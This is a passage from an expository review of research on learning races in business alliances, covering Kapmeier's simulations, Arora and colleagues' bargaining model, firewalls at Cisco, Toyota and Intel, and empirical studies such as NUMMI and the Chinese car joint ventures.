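Kapmeier's 2003 model leaves out private benefits. Two firms send people to a joint project, where they learn together and turn some of what they learn into benefits such as patents. Under normal conditions each person learns half a "knowledge point" a week, and the group forgets 1 per cent of what it knows. Each firm has a target for how much benefit it wants from the alliance, which is higher if its relative scope is larger. It withdraws its people once it sees that it has reached the target. Each firm also tries to keep its staffing in line with its partner's.

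When both firms wanted three units of benefit, they sent more and more people until about week 20, then left together, having reached their targets. Kapmeier then doubled the second firm's target, as if the alliance covered more of its business. The second firm sent many more people, which sped up the work and helped the first firm reach its smaller target sooner. The first firm left in about week 17, when the second had only about half of what it wanted. The second firm ended with roughly 60 per cent of its target.

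Much the same happened when the firms began with equal targets and the second firm raised its target in week 7. The first firm left once it was satisfied, and the second followed a few weeks later with about half of its new target. When both firms raised their targets together in week 5, they stayed until about week 60 and both succeeded.

Kapmeier concluded that a partner can leave too early even when all the benefits are common. This differs from the result in Khanna and colleagues' 1998 model because the two models describe different kinds of common benefit. In the 1998 model, the benefits begin only when both firms have finished learning, so neither can collect its share and leave before then. In Kapmeier's, they arrive gradually and each firm wants only a limited amount, so one can leave once it has enough. A product that needs both firms' skills is closer to the 1998 model, while a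 series of joint patents is closer to Kapmeier's.

*Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* (Kapmeier, 2005) then gave one of the firms a private goal. The two partners aim for 30 patents, to be split equally, in a field that could yield at most 45. Firm 1 may also want some of the joint knowledge for an unrelated business. When it has enough, its scientists become less open with their colleagues from firm 2, who respond in kind. Firm 2's managers notice, lose trust in firm 1 and begin to withdraw their people. Firm 1's managers then do the same.

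Kapmeier based the idea that partners match each other's withdrawals partly on a case that Gulati, Khanna and Nohria described in 1994. An Indian firm withdrew considerable resources from an alliance with an American firm. The American firm withdrew a similar amount, and the alliance ended soon afterwards.

When the simulated partners had no private goal, they were 60 per cent of the way to their target by week 17 and reached it around week 30. Trust stayed perfect because only private learning can reduce it in this model. Kapmeier points out that the same run could describe firms with private goals, if gatekeepers, who control what knowledge leaves the project, stop them from acting on those goals.

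In the next run, firm 1 wanted enough knowledge for ten patents of its own. Its scientists began to become less open after week 10, and by the end firm 2's managers had almost no trust in firm 1's managers. But this happened too slowly to affect the joint work, and the partners still reached their target. Kapmeier thought firm 2 would feel betrayed even though it got its patents, and that firm 1 might have trouble finding partners in future.

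When firm 1 wanted only enough knowledge for two patents, the alliance did much worse. Firm 1 soon had what it needed, and its scientists became less open before most of the joint work was done. Firm 2 withdrew its people in about week 17, and the partners ended with about 55 per cent of the patents they had planned. Firm 1 ended with more private knowledge than it had wanted, because knowledge kept spilling over from the alliance after the firm had reached its goal.

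Kapmeier's finding that a smaller private goal did more harm doesn't contradict Khanna and colleagues, who expected the most competition where private benefits were large. Kapmeier changed how much firm 1 wanted to learn, whereas Khanna and colleagues were concerned with how much the learning was worth. A small lesson can be very valuable, and if it is also quick to learn, the firm will finish long before the joint work is done and have to wait. In the example above, if A had needed only three months to learn its lesson, waiting for B would have cost it 60, and A would have left even the wider alliance.

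Firm 1's behaviour in the last run is hard to defend as a business decision. It was due to receive 15 patents from the alliance and lost almost half of them because its scientists stopped sharing once they had enough for two. A firm in the 1998 model would weigh the joint patents against the cost of staying open, and would probably have kept sharing. Kapmeier's firm doesn't make this comparison because its scientists follow a fixed rule for when to stop sharing.

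The figures come from Kapmeier's assumptions rather than an actual alliance, and Kapmeier described the 2005 results as preliminary. The sequence of events is more useful than the percentages. A partner may start to withdraw by answering fewer questions, well before its managers decide to leave, and the other firm's engineers are likely to notice first.

### Is the model too simple?

Andrew Inkpen, who had studied the instability of joint ventures with Paul Beamish, found some of the model's concepts interesting. But in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000), he argued that relying on simple economic models had left the framework "somewhat disconnected from the process of alliance management".

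A manager might agree. A's decision in the example was simple because A knew what the lesson was worth, when it had finished learning and how long B still needed. Managers often know none of these things. One company in Hamel's study did not know how much it had told its partner. Learning seldom has an obvious end, and a firm rarely makes a single decision to stop cooperating. Different departments may lose interest at different times.

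In *The economic modeling of strategy process* (2000), a reply in the same issue of the *Strategic Management Journal*, Khanna, Gulati and Nohria argued that their work was an economic model of strategy process. Management scholars often distinguish the content of a strategy, which is what a firm decides to do, from the process, which is how the firm reaches its decisions and carries them out. Researchers usually study process by spending time in firms and talking to managers. Khanna and colleagues thought that the "clean models" of economics and the "dirty hands" of this fieldwork were complementary.

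The reply is persuasive as a defence of modelling. The model gives a reason why some firms want to learn more than others, and researchers can use fieldwork to find out whether managers saw their position this way and acted on it. But the reply is less helpful to a manager who wants to use the model, because the manager still has to guess how far the partner has got with its learning.

Khanna and colleagues acknowledged in 1998 that firms might depart from the behaviour their model recommends. A firm might stay too long because nobody has told its senior managers that the engineers have learned what they came for, or leave too soon because it underestimates how much more there is to learn. If such mistakes are common, the model will predict poorly what happens in any one alliance, though it could still correctly predict which partner is more likely to leave first across many alliances.

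To find out, researchers would need to measure relative scope before the partners started learning. This should be easier than measuring learning intent, because an outsider can at least list the markets in which each firm sells, without asking its managers what they hoped to learn.

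## Why would the stronger learner hold back?

A firm that expects to lose a learning race can refuse to enter it. According to Arora and colleagues, Inkpen argued in a 2002 survey of research on learning in alliances that the idea of a race was "largely unrealistic" because it was unclear why a likely loser would take part.

The weaker learner may not know that it is losing, as seems to have been the case for several of the Western firms that Hamel studied. But a firm that has watched a competitor lose its business to a partner will be harder to surprise. It may stay out of the alliance, or join and tell its engineers to say as little as possible. The stronger learner may therefore have to make the alliance attractive to a partner that it could easily out-learn.

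### The learning dilemma

*The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* (Larsson and colleagues, 1998) described a conflict between learning together and dividing up what the partners learn. A firm that explains things freely is a good partner, but its openness encourages the other firm to take as much as it can and give little back. Doing so undermines the joint learning that made the alliance worthwhile.

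They used two of Hamel's factors, receptivity and transparency, to distinguish five strategies:

| Strategy | Receptivity | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | High | High |
| Competition | High | Low |
| Compromise | Moderate | Moderate |
| Accommodation | Low | High |
| Avoidance | Low | Low |

How much the partners learn depends on both firms' strategies. Hamel and colleagues in effect advise managers to compete, which works well against an accommodating partner but badly against one that also competes.

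Larsson and colleagues compared their framework with earlier case studies and surveys, which partly supported it. The comparison was difficult because some earlier researchers had left out either receptivity or transparency, and so could not show how the partners' strategies combined. Larsson and colleagues expected joint learning to go better when the partners had worked together before, trusted each other, took a long view and had a lot to gain.

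Arora and colleagues used an economic model to work out when a strong firm would gain by moving toward accommodation. A firm that accommodates reveals a lot and takes in little, so it seems to be giving its knowledge away.

### How learning changes the bargain

In the model, two firms can create a joint project worth *V* if both share their knowledge. Sharing costs *I* in total, and each firm pays half. If neither shares, each earns zero, which stands for what it would have earned without the project.

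After sharing, each firm has an outside option, which consists of the rival benefits it could get by leaving. Call this *F* for the stronger learner and *A* for the weaker one. The firms then divide *V* as in the earlier example of a joint venture that earned 100 a year: each gets its outside option plus half of whatever remains. Once we subtract the cost of sharing, the payoffs are:

- Strong firm: *F* + ½(*V* − *F* − *A*) − ½*I*
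- Weak firm: *A* + ½(*V* − *F* − *A*) − ½*I*

The weak firm will share only if its payoff, (*V* − *I* − *F* + *A*)/2, is at least zero. So *V* − *I* must be at least *F* − *A*, the gap between the two firms' outside options. The strong firm's condition is the same with *F* and *A* swapped, and it is easier to meet because *F* is larger. Both firms will therefore share only if the weak firm's condition is met.

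Sharing is efficient, meaning that the two firms gain from it in total, whenever *V* is at least *I*. The outside options affect only how the firms divide *V*, not whether sharing is efficient. But they can still prevent an efficient project. If *V* − *I* is positive but smaller than the gap, the weak firm will refuse to share.

The gap matters because each extra unit of *F* moves half a unit of the joint value from the weak firm to the strong one, while each extra unit of *A* moves half a unit back. If both outside options rise by the same amount, the division stays the same. A firm can therefore let its partner learn a great deal, as long as it learns about as much itself.

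In this version of the model, *V* is at least as large as *F* and *A* together, so once the firms have shared, they do better by staying together. In Khanna and colleagues' model, by contrast, the faster learner may leave. In this version, the strong firm gets a larger share just because it could leave, and the weak firm may refuse to cooperate because it foresees this.

### An example

Suppose the project is worth 100, sharing costs 40, and the weak firm's outside option is 15. The strong firm learns so well that its outside option is 80.

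The outside options are worth 95 together, which leaves 5 to split. The weak firm would get 15 plus 2.5, minus 20 for its part of the cost, leaving it with −2.5, so it refuses to share. The strong firm would have earned 62.5 if its partner had shared, but gets nothing.

Now suppose the strong firm limits its learning so that its outside option is only 50. The firms then have 35 to split, or 17.5 each. The strong firm ends with 47.5 and the weak firm with 12.5, so both are willing to share. The strong firm gets 15 less than the 62.5, which it had no way of getting.

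A limit of 50 is stricter than necessary. At 75 the weak firm would just break even, and the strong firm would earn 60. But managers can only guess at these numbers. A firm that sets the limit at 75 will lose the whole project if its partner's estimate is slightly more pessimistic than its own.

The strong firm could also close the gap by teaching its partner more. If the weak firm's outside option rose from 15 to 20, the weak firm would break even without the strong firm holding back. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why Toyota was willing to teach General Motors, although Toyota may also have thought its methods were too hard to copy for the teaching to matter.

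### When does holding back pay?

In a fuller version of the model, each firm chooses a high or low absorptive capacity before either shares anything. Both cost the same, so a firm never chooses the low one to save money. Even with low capacity, the strong firm learns at least as well as the weak firm does with high capacity.

Arora and colleagues found three possible outcomes, depending on how *V* − *I* compares with two gaps, both of which assume that the weak firm learns all it can. The smaller gap is what remains if the strong firm holds back, which is 50 − 15 = 35 in the example. The larger gap is what remains if it doesn't, which is 80 − 15 = 65.

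| *V* − *I* | In the example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below the smaller gap | Less than 35 | The firms do not share |
| At least the smaller gap but below the larger | From 35 to just under 65 | Both share, and only the strong firm holds back |
| At least the larger gap | 65 or more | Both share and learn all they can |

The original example falls in the middle row, because *V* − *I* is 60. If sharing cost 70 instead of 40, *V* − *I* would be 30. The weak firm would then lose 2.5 even if the strong firm held back, so the firms would forgo a total gain of 30.

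If sharing still cost 40 but the project were worth 110, *V* − *I* would be 70, and the firms would race. The strong firm would earn 67.5 and the weak firm 2.5. This answers Inkpen's question, at least in theory. The weak firm learns less and gets a much smaller share, but it still does better than if it had stayed away.

The weaker learner never gains by holding back, because learning more improves its own position and makes the alliance less lopsided. So Hamel and colleagues' advice to learn as much as possible suits the weaker learner, but the stronger one should follow it only when the project is valuable enough. Arora and colleagues think this may be one reason researchers have found few firms that seem intent on racing.

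### Making the limit believable

A promise by the strong firm to hold back is not enough. Once the weak firm has shared, the strong firm would earn 62.5 with an outside option of 80 and 47.5 with one of 50. It would secretly remove the limit if it could do so for less than the difference of 15. The weak firm knows this, so it would refuse to share.

The limit must therefore be visible to the weak firm before it shares, and hard for the strong firm to reverse afterwards. The strong firm can use an internal firewall, which restricts communication between departments so that what its engineers learn does not reach the colleagues who would use it. Making the engineers themselves worse at learning would be difficult.

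In *Strategic Alliances* (2008), a short book for managers based on experience at Cisco, Steve Steinhilber recommended that partners specify in their agreement what information they will share and how each may use it. He added that sometimes only certain employees should see the information, with a firewall between them and any group in the company that is developing similar technology.

Arora and colleagues interpret these firewalls as a way for Cisco to limit its own learning. If an alliance broke down, Cisco could remove the firewall and use whatever its staff had learned. But its other groups would start late, so Cisco's outside option would be worth less. Its former partner would also have more time before facing competition from Cisco. A firewall can therefore reassure a partner even if it lasts no longer than the alliance.

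Cisco might also have wanted firewalls for legal reasons. Steinhilber wrote of "tainting" groups that were working independently. A company can more easily show that its engineers did not copy a partner's secrets if they never saw them.

### Toyota's consultants

Toyota depends on its suppliers to make good parts cheaply, so it sends them free consultants. But a supplier that lets a customer's consultants into its factory may worry, as Nypro did, that the customer will use what it learns to hold down prices. *Creating and managing a high‐performance knowledge‐sharing network* (Dyer and Nobeoka, 2000) describes how Toyota separated the consultants from its purchasing division to ease this fear. Hajime Ohba, who ran the American consulting centre, said that the consultants' job was "not to worry about who gets the additional profits".

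By November 1996 the American centre's consultants had completed 31 projects with suppliers. On average, output per worker had risen by 124 per cent and inventories had fallen by 75 per cent. Toyota didn't demand an immediate price cut or a share of the savings, although suppliers said they often passed some on because they felt obliged to.

However, the separation was incomplete. Dyer and Nobeoka describe an American supplier that had made many of the changes Toyota's consultants suggested but still could not meet its target cost. When its executives asked for a higher price, the purchasing manager went through a list of the consultants' suggestions with them and found that the supplier had carried out only about two-thirds. The manager politely told them to come back when they had finished the rest, and said they would not need the increase by then.

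The purchasing manager used the list to put off a price increase, though not to demand a price cut. Suppliers also usually asked for the consultants through the purchasing division, so the consultants and the division were always closely linked. Suppliers kept working with the consultants anyway, perhaps because the help was worth more to them than the bargaining power they lost. This is consistent with the model, in which a large enough *V* − *I* leads a weak firm to share even with a partner whose limits are unreliable.

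### Intel's separate laboratory

Intel had a similar problem with companies that made products such as graphics cards. New products like these increased demand for Intel's microprocessors, but Intel also wanted profitable businesses in those markets. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, found that Intel did not believe it could enter all of them. It needed other companies to do so, even though they had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze their profits later.

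One of Intel's solutions was to give the work of encouraging other companies to a separate laboratory, the Intel Architecture Lab, which had no products and did not have to make a profit. Its head, Craig Kinnie, said the separation had to be "observable from the outside" and that outsiders would trust the laboratory less if it were part of the product groups.

The laboratory's separation was easy to see, but Intel could have reversed it by reorganizing. Knowing that it would need other companies' help again with its next products probably discouraged Intel from doing so. The separation also left Intel's product groups free to enter a market by themselves.

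Arora and colleagues point out that the leading firm held back at Cisco, Toyota and Intel, as their model predicts. But they chose these companies as illustrations and rely largely on what the companies' own managers said. To show that the firewalls worked, a researcher would need to compare how much partners shared with and without them. Dyer and Nobeoka offer evidence that suppliers learned faster after joining Toyota's network, but the consultants' teaching might have caused this even without a firewall.

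### Why not pay the weaker firm?

In the example, the weak firm refuses to share because it would lose 2.5, while the strong firm would gain 62.5. An offer of 5 from the strong firm may not solve the problem, because a court cannot verify sharing. The weak firm could take the 5, reveal nothing of value, and avoid the loss of 2.5 as well.

A fee for ending the alliance early would fail for a similar reason. Suppose the strong firm promises to pay the weak firm 10 if the alliance ends before the project is complete. The promise would strengthen the weak firm's bargaining position, so it would earn 7.5 if it shared. But it could earn 10 by refusing to share and waiting for the alliance to end. Raising the fee wouldn't help, because the weak firm would still earn 2.5 more by refusing than by sharing.

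An equity alliance works better. The partners agree in advance how to divide the extra value of staying together, such as through their shares in a joint venture. In the example, this extra value is 5, and the weak firm just breaks even if it gets all of it. The strong firm earns 60, more than the 47.5 it would earn by limiting its outside option to 50. But this works only if the partners cannot renegotiate after sharing, when the strong firm would have reason to ask for a better deal. It also fails if the strong firm's outside option is any higher. At 81, the extra value would be only 4, too little to cover the weak firm's costs.

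### What the model assumes

In the model, each firm either shares or doesn't, and sharing adds nothing to the project's value unless both do it. Real partners can share a little, as Nypro and Vistakon did. They may also fail to share even when the condition holds, because if each firm expects the other to reveal nothing, neither has a reason to share first.

In the model, the value of the project also doesn't depend on how well the strong firm learns. In practice, a firewall may keep engineers from consulting colleagues who could have solved a problem in the joint work. Arora and colleagues say they could easily let greater absorptive capacity raise *V*, but this would add no insight. But the effect would matter to a manager deciding how strict to make a firewall. In the example, limiting the strong firm's outside option to 50 is still worthwhile if it lowers the project's value from 100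 to 75. Below 75, the weak firm would again refuse to share.

The firms in the model deal with each other only once. A firm that expects to need many partners has another reason to hold back, because partners it treats badly may warn the others. That risk might matter as much to a company such as Cisco as the terms of any one alliance.

So far, both firms have also known in advance what the project would be worth. Arora and colleagues found that more uncertainty about that value can make firms more willing to share. Suppose the project is equally likely to be worth 60 or 140, which still averages 100, and the strong firm does not limit its learning. If the project is worth 60, the firms separate and the weak firm keeps its outside option of 15. If it is worth 140, the weak firm gets 37.5. After costs, the weak firm can expect to earn 6.25 instead of losing 2.5, so it shares. This assumes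 that the firm cares only about its average payoff. A small firm that could not survive a loss might still refuse.

The weak firm may also benefit if the strong firm doesn't know the weak firm's outside option. The strong firm then has to guess how much to offer and will sometimes offer too little, which ends an alliance that both should have continued. But this uncertainty can improve the weak firm's bargaining position so much that it becomes willing to share in the first place.

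### Adding another partner

A strong firm may be able to reassure one partner by taking on another. Arora and colleagues imagine a firm that learns about artificial intelligence from two partners. If it left one alliance, it could use what it had learned to build a rival product for classifying images. If it left both, it could also build a less valuable product for recognizing speech. So what it learns from the second partner adds less to its outside option than what it learned from the first.

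Suppose each project is worth 100, sharing costs 40 per project, the partners have no outside options, and leaving one alliance would bring the strong firm 70. A single partner would lose 5 by sharing, so it would refuse. Now suppose the strong firm has a second partner with similar knowledge, so leaving both alliances would bring it 95 instead of 140. Arora and colleagues divide the gains by what each firm adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the firms could join. Each partner would then earn 2.5, so both would be willing to share.

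But similar partners can also replace each other. If the strong firm dropped one, the other might help it complete a rival product, and this risk makes both partners more cautious about sharing. So the strong firm often does best with partners that are neither very similar nor very different.

Studies of firms with several alliances have found conflicting effects of similarity between partners. Some found that moderate similarity was best, some found that results steadily improved or worsened as similarity increased, and one found no significant relationship. Arora and colleagues suggest that their model can explain this variety, but a model that fits so many patterns is hard to prove wrong. A better test would separately measure how much the partners' knowledge overlaps and how easily one partner could do the other's work.

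## Do alliance partners really race?

Neither economic models nor Hamel's nine cases can show how often alliance partners race. Other researchers have looked for signs of racing in data on many alliances.

If alliance partners race to learn from each other, their skills should become more alike as each absorbs what the other knows. One partner should gain more than the other, and the faster learner should leave the alliance or buy the other out soon after it has learned what it wanted.

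Each sign can also have an innocent explanation. Partners that willingly teach each other also become more alike. One partner may gain more because it had better products to sell. Firms close ventures that lose money, whether or not anybody learned anything. The most convincing evidence would be an alliance in which one firm caught up with its partner's skills and then left, but most researchers have measured only the learning or only the ending.

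### Do partners become more alike?

Mowery and colleagues looked for learning in 792 alliances formed in 1985 and 1986, each with at least one American partner. An American patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so a firm that absorbs its partner's technology should begin to cite the partner's patents more often. Mowery and colleagues calculated the share of each firm's citations that went to its partner's patents before and after the alliance began, and added the two partners' shares. They did the same for 858 pairs of firms with no known alliance.

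On average, overlap rose barely more between partners than between unallied firms. But when the researchers compared the size of the changes regardless of direction, partners' overlap had moved by about 0.6 percentage points more. That is a large difference, because the partners' combined share had initially averaged only about 0.6 per cent. The researchers concluded that alliances had made some partners more alike and others less alike, and that the two effects largely cancelled out.

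Overlap rose in 191 of the alliances, or 24 per cent, and fell or stayed the same in the others. But going by the averages in the paper, the rises made up nearly two-thirds of all the change in overlap, up or down.

The comparison with unallied firms probably exaggerates the effect of alliances. Mowery and colleagues paired the unallied firms at random, so many of the pairs must have worked in unrelated fields and rarely cited each other. Their overlap started near zero and had little room to fall. Firms tend to pick partners whose technology already overlaps with their own, so the overlap between allied firms had more room to move in either direction, with or without an alliance. A fairer comparison would use unallied pairs that started with the same overlap.

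Patents also measure know-how poorly. Mowery and colleagues assumed that know-how and patented knowledge tend to be transferred together, which may be truer of chip design than of manufacturing. General Motors could have learned to run its assembly lines as Toyota did without citing any Toyota patents.

Among the 191 alliances where overlap rose, it rose more in equity joint ventures than in alliances based only on a contract. Licences and other one-way deals had the smallest increases. This supports Kogut's view that legal structure affects how much partners learn. Partners in the same industry had smaller increases than partners in different industries. Competitors may guard their knowledge more closely or have less to learn from each other.

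The results also do not support the claim that Japanese firms are unusually good learners. They absorbed slightly less from American partners than other foreign firms did, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Mowery and colleagues suggested that Japanese firms had by then caught up or taken the lead in many industries, and so had become worth learning from. This would fit the idea that learning depends on which partner is behind rather than on national character.

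### Why would partners grow apart?

In 1995, Robert Grant and Charles Baden-Fuller proposed a theory in which firms form alliances to use each other's knowledge without acquiring it. Mowery and colleagues used this theory to explain why some partners' technologies had diverged. A firm that can use its partner's skill can spend its money on its own speciality instead.

Nakamura, Shaver and Yeung (1996), in *An empirical investigation of joint venture dynamics*, added a reason why a firm might not race even if it could win. Suppose a firm that is strong in production forms a venture with one that is strong in marketing. The producer may be able to copy its partner's current marketing skills but not improve them as fast as the partner does. The copied skills would soon be out of date, so the producer does better to keep the partner and concentrate on production.

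They therefore expected a venture to last if its parent companies became more different, and to break up if the parents became more alike and no longer needed each other.

To test this, Nakamura and colleagues used data from 1984 to 1988 on 41 manufacturing ventures in Japan, each with an American and a Japanese parent. They could not follow the parents over the whole life of a venture, so they compared ventures of different ages. The parents of a young venture should be quite different from each other, because firms look for partners with skills they lack. The parents of an old venture should be different too, because ventures whose parents had become alike would already have closed. Some middle-aged ventures should be heading for a break-up, so parents in that group should be more alike on average. The data fitted this pattern.

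This evidence is weak, though. The researchers judged how similar two parents were by comparing the share of sales each spent on research and the share each made abroad. But the average venture's sales were only about 1 per cent of the average Japanese parent's, so a venture is unlikely to have changed these figures much. The oldest ventures also dated from before 1973, when Japan still restricted foreign ownership, so their parents may have been an unusual match from the start.

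The two studies make it plausible that many partners specialize instead of racing. They don't establish how many, and neither links what a particular firm learned to its decision to stay in the alliance or leave.

### How do alliances end?

Several well-known studies found that between one-third and two-thirds of international joint ventures eventually break up, but a breakup is not necessarily a sign of racing. Hennart, Kim and Zeng (1998), in *The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes*, pointed out that all foreign affiliates face ordinary business risks and that their owners may sell them. A firm's wholly owned subsidiaries also close or change hands, even though they involve no partner that could out-learn the firm.

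A more informative approach is to compare alliances that offer a lot to learn with alliances that offer little. Dussauge, Garrette and Mitchell (2000) did this in *Learning from competing partners* for alliances between competitors in Europe, North America and Asia. They distinguished link alliances, where the partners contribute different capabilities, from scale alliances, where they contribute similar ones. A carmaker forms a link alliance when it supplies a design to a competitor with a good sales network. Two carmakers form a scale alliance when they build an engine plant together because neither needs a whole plant to itself.

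Partners were more likely to reorganize link alliances than scale alliances, and one partner was more likely to take over a link alliance. Scale alliances more often continued without material change. Both types were equally likely to shut down, and did so at similar ages.

Dussauge and colleagues concluded that partners learn more in link alliances. This makes sense, because a firm has little reason to race for a skill it already has. The equal rate of closure is more surprising, because link alliances should close more often if the winner of a race left. Perhaps a firm that has learned to do its partner's work would rather buy the venture than close it, since the business is still worth having.

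However, the researchers inferred the learning from the outcomes, so the outcomes cannot also confirm that learning caused them. A partner may sell its share because it needs the money, for example. Link alliances might also need more reorganizing even if nobody learned anything, because different businesses are harder to fit together than similar ones.

In *Asymmetric performance* (2004), the same three researchers examined 135 alliances between competing carmakers from 1966 to 1995. They found that the partners' relative market shares changed more after link alliances than after scale alliances, which fits their view that link alliances give partners unequal chances to learn. But market share also depends on many other things, including the quality of new models and the price of fuel, and a carmaker may gain share from a link alliance because its partner's dealers sell its cars well.

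Managers seem to think link alliances are more dangerous than scale alliances. Garrette, Dussauge and Mitchell found in *Alliances With Competitors* that firms were more likely to choose strong protection in link alliances and were more concerned with coordinating the work in scale alliances. If the protection worked, the difference in outcomes between the two types would have been even larger without it.

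### Were Japanese ventures Trojan horses?

Reich and Mankin's warning about Japanese partners led other researchers to test what they called the Trojan horse hypothesis. The hypothesis is that Japanese firms enter joint ventures to take their partners' knowledge and end the ventures once they have it.

Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999), in *‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’?*, compiled a full data set of Japanese firms' joint ventures in the United States and followed the ventures over time. The Japanese partners did not behave as the hypothesis predicted. This is stronger evidence than a few more case studies would be, because a researcher who includes every venture cannot select only the memorable betrayals.

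Ishii and Hennart (2009), in *Do Japanese investors use their joint ventures with European partners in Europe*, studied every two-partner Japanese–European venture that was manufacturing in Europe in 1987. They worked out how a venture would develop if the Japanese partner wanted to take knowledge and how it would develop if the partners wanted to specialize, then counted how many ventures had followed each path by 1996. Specialization explained the Japanese firms' behaviour better.

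Their method favoured the Trojan horse hypothesis, because ventures can end for reasons unrelated to taking knowledge and some of those endings would look the same from outside, but the results still went against it. However, the count could also miss cases where one partner learned from the other slowly. Hamel described a Japanese firm that learned its American partner's business over a 20-year alliance. A researcher who judged that alliance by its length after ten years would probably have taken it for successful specialization.

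The data are good evidence that Japanese firms did not typically learn quickly and leave, but weaker evidence about what they learned while they stayed.

### Intent and ambiguity

Hamel thought that firms learn more when they set out to learn. Simonin (2004), in *An empirical investigation of the process of knowledge transfer*, tested this with data on 147 multinationals, along with other possible influences on how much technological knowledge a firm acquired from its partner. Learning intent had the strongest positive effect. The greatest obstacle was ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about what exactly makes the partner's skill work.

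In Simonin's model, knowledge is ambiguous mainly when it is hard to put into words or when the partner is deliberately unhelpful. The effect of a partner's protectiveness depended on the learning firm's size and culture, the legal form of the alliance, and whether the partners competed.

This supports Hamel on intent, with a much larger sample than his nine alliances. But Simonin's data come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether the intent came before the learning. A firm can also be determined to learn without racing, because it may be happy for its partner to learn just as much or be in no hurry to leave.

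Ambiguity limits racing because a firm cannot plan to learn a skill and leave in three years if it doesn't yet know what the skill consists of.

### General Motors and Toyota

NUMMI is a good example because General Motors had a strong intent to learn, and its partner, Toyota, was willing to teach. The venture began making cars in 1984 in a former General Motors assembly plant in Fremont, California. General Motors could send its managers to work there and see Toyota's methods every day.

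At first, General Motors learned little from NUMMI that it could use elsewhere. Inkpen (2008), in *Knowledge transfer and international joint ventures*, traced how the knowledge eventually reached the rest of the company. General Motors began by copying particular tools, such as the andon cord, which a worker pulls to signal a problem on the line, and the error-proofing station, which makes it harder to fit a part wrongly. Inkpen found that this failed because the tools work only where the plant already has a team structure around them. If nobody has the time or authority to help when a worker pulls the cord, pulling it only stops the line.

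The first advisers to return from NUMMI also had trouble, because they had seen the whole system work but their colleagues had not, and the two groups lacked a common language for discussing it. Inkpen describes these advisers as isolated, wandering from plant to plant without passing much on. Cohen and Levinthal had stressed this problem of communication inside the firm.

General Motors got better at transferring knowledge from NUMMI once it treated this as a job in itself and set up systematic ways to do it. Inkpen (2005), in *Learning through alliances*, wrote that this knowledge played a key part in the company's steady gains in quality and productivity over the following decades. He thought this was unusual, and that firms more often learn little from their partners.

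Toyota had the easier task, because it could learn to run an American plant by running one. In 1988 it began making cars at its own plant in Kentucky. By then it had presumably learned most of what it needed from General Motors, so if the partners had been racing, it would have left. But NUMMI continued for another two decades, until General Motors withdrew during its bankruptcy in 2009 and Toyota closed the plant the following year.

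Khanna and colleagues' model can explain why Toyota stayed. NUMMI made cars that both companies sold, so the common benefits didn't end when Toyota finished learning. In the 1998 model, those benefits would start only after General Motors had finished too, but NUMMI could make good cars whether or not anyone at General Motors' other plants understood how.

Toyota taught a competitor partly because it wanted help building cars in America in return. The United States had pressed Japan to limit its car exports since 1981, so Toyota had good reason to build there, and a partner with an existing plant and workforce made this less risky. General Motors might not have joined if it had expected to learn nothing.

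Toyota may also have judged that it had little to lose. It kept its car designs and its handling of suppliers to itself as far as it could. It mostly revealed know-how, and the failed attempts to copy this suggest that being open carried little risk. Toyota was also still improving its methods, which made copying them less of a threat.

We don't know which of these reasons mattered most to Toyota's managers. Toyota might also have been less open if it had expected General Motors to learn faster, in which case it was still competing even while it shared what it knew.

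### Do investors reward the better learner?

If races are common in some industries, investors should care which partner is likely to win. In *Asymmetric Learning Capabilities and Stock Market Returns*, Yang, Zheng and Zaheer (2015) examined 610 research and development alliances in the American computing and biopharmaceutical industries from 1984 to 2003. They used an event study, which compares how a firm's shares move around the time of some news with how they would normally move given the rest of the market. The difference is an estimate of what investors think the news is worth.

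The partner that was better at learning the other's particular know-how earned higher returns. Its advantage was greater when the two firms served similar markets and smaller when the alliance involved equity.

An event study measures what investors expect, and they can be wrong. They might also favour the better learner only because they expect it to do more with the joint technology, which would not require a race. But that doesn't explain well why a given gap in learning ability is worth more when the partners compete in similar markets. The difference makes sense if investors expect the better learner to use its new knowledge against its partner.

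Such a gain would be a private benefit under Khanna's broader definition, even though it comes from the alliance's own field. The stock-market results therefore suggest that the broader definition is more useful when partners compete.

Yang and colleagues argued that equity gives firms a reason to restrain this kind of learning, while Mowery and colleagues found that equity ventures transferred more technology. Both could be right, because a firm that owns part of the joint business may well teach more freely and have less to gain from out-learning its partner. Both partners would then learn a lot, and it would matter less which one learned more.

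The same reasoning may explain why partners in the same industry seemed to learn less from each other in the patent data, even though investors cared more about which partner would learn faster. A firm that expects a race has reason to hide what it knows, so partners may learn less in the alliances where they compete hardest to learn. If so, a researcher who looks only for converging skills would miss some races.

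### Can a partner benefit from what it loses?

It is also hard to say who has won a race, because knowledge usually flows both ways even when one partner learns more. Friedmann (2022), in *Revisiting the Dynamics of Knowledge Spillover in Interfirm Alliances*, studied what happens when a partner takes a firm's knowledge, combines that knowledge with its own, and produces new inventions. The firm that lost the knowledge can study those inventions and may find uses for its own technology that its engineers had overlooked. Friedmann calls this knowledge "spillback" and found that firms could benefit from it if they had not lost too much and the partner had done something new with what it took.

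A firm that once did most of the learning in its alliances may later be the one its partners learn from. Friedmann, Lavie and Rademaker (2024), in *Does the Predator Become the Prey?*, analysed 529 alliances of East Asian firms from 1999 to 2015. Firms that had become skilled at getting past their partners' protection were better at protecting their own knowledge in later alliances. In effect, they had learned from their partners both the technology and how to guard it, although further gains in skill improved their protection by less and less.

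If this is general, a successful learner is a poor target for the next firm that wants to race, and a partner's past behaviour may be a bad guide. A firm that learned attentively from its partners in the 1980s might be the most guarded in the industry 20 years later.

### Joint ventures in the Chinese car industry

For decades China required foreign carmakers to form joint ventures with domestic ones to make and sell cars there. From 1994 it capped the foreign partner's share at 50 per cent. China was openly offering access to its market in exchange for technology, so if alliance partners ever absorb each other's skills, they should have done so in these ventures.

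Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, measured how much the Chinese partners learned. Their data covered nearly all car models made in China from 2001 to 2014 and included how often different parts failed and how drivers rated them. Over this period the malfunction rate of domestic models fell by more than 75 per cent. It was 65 per cent higher than that of joint-venture models in 2001, but only 33 per cent higher by 2014.

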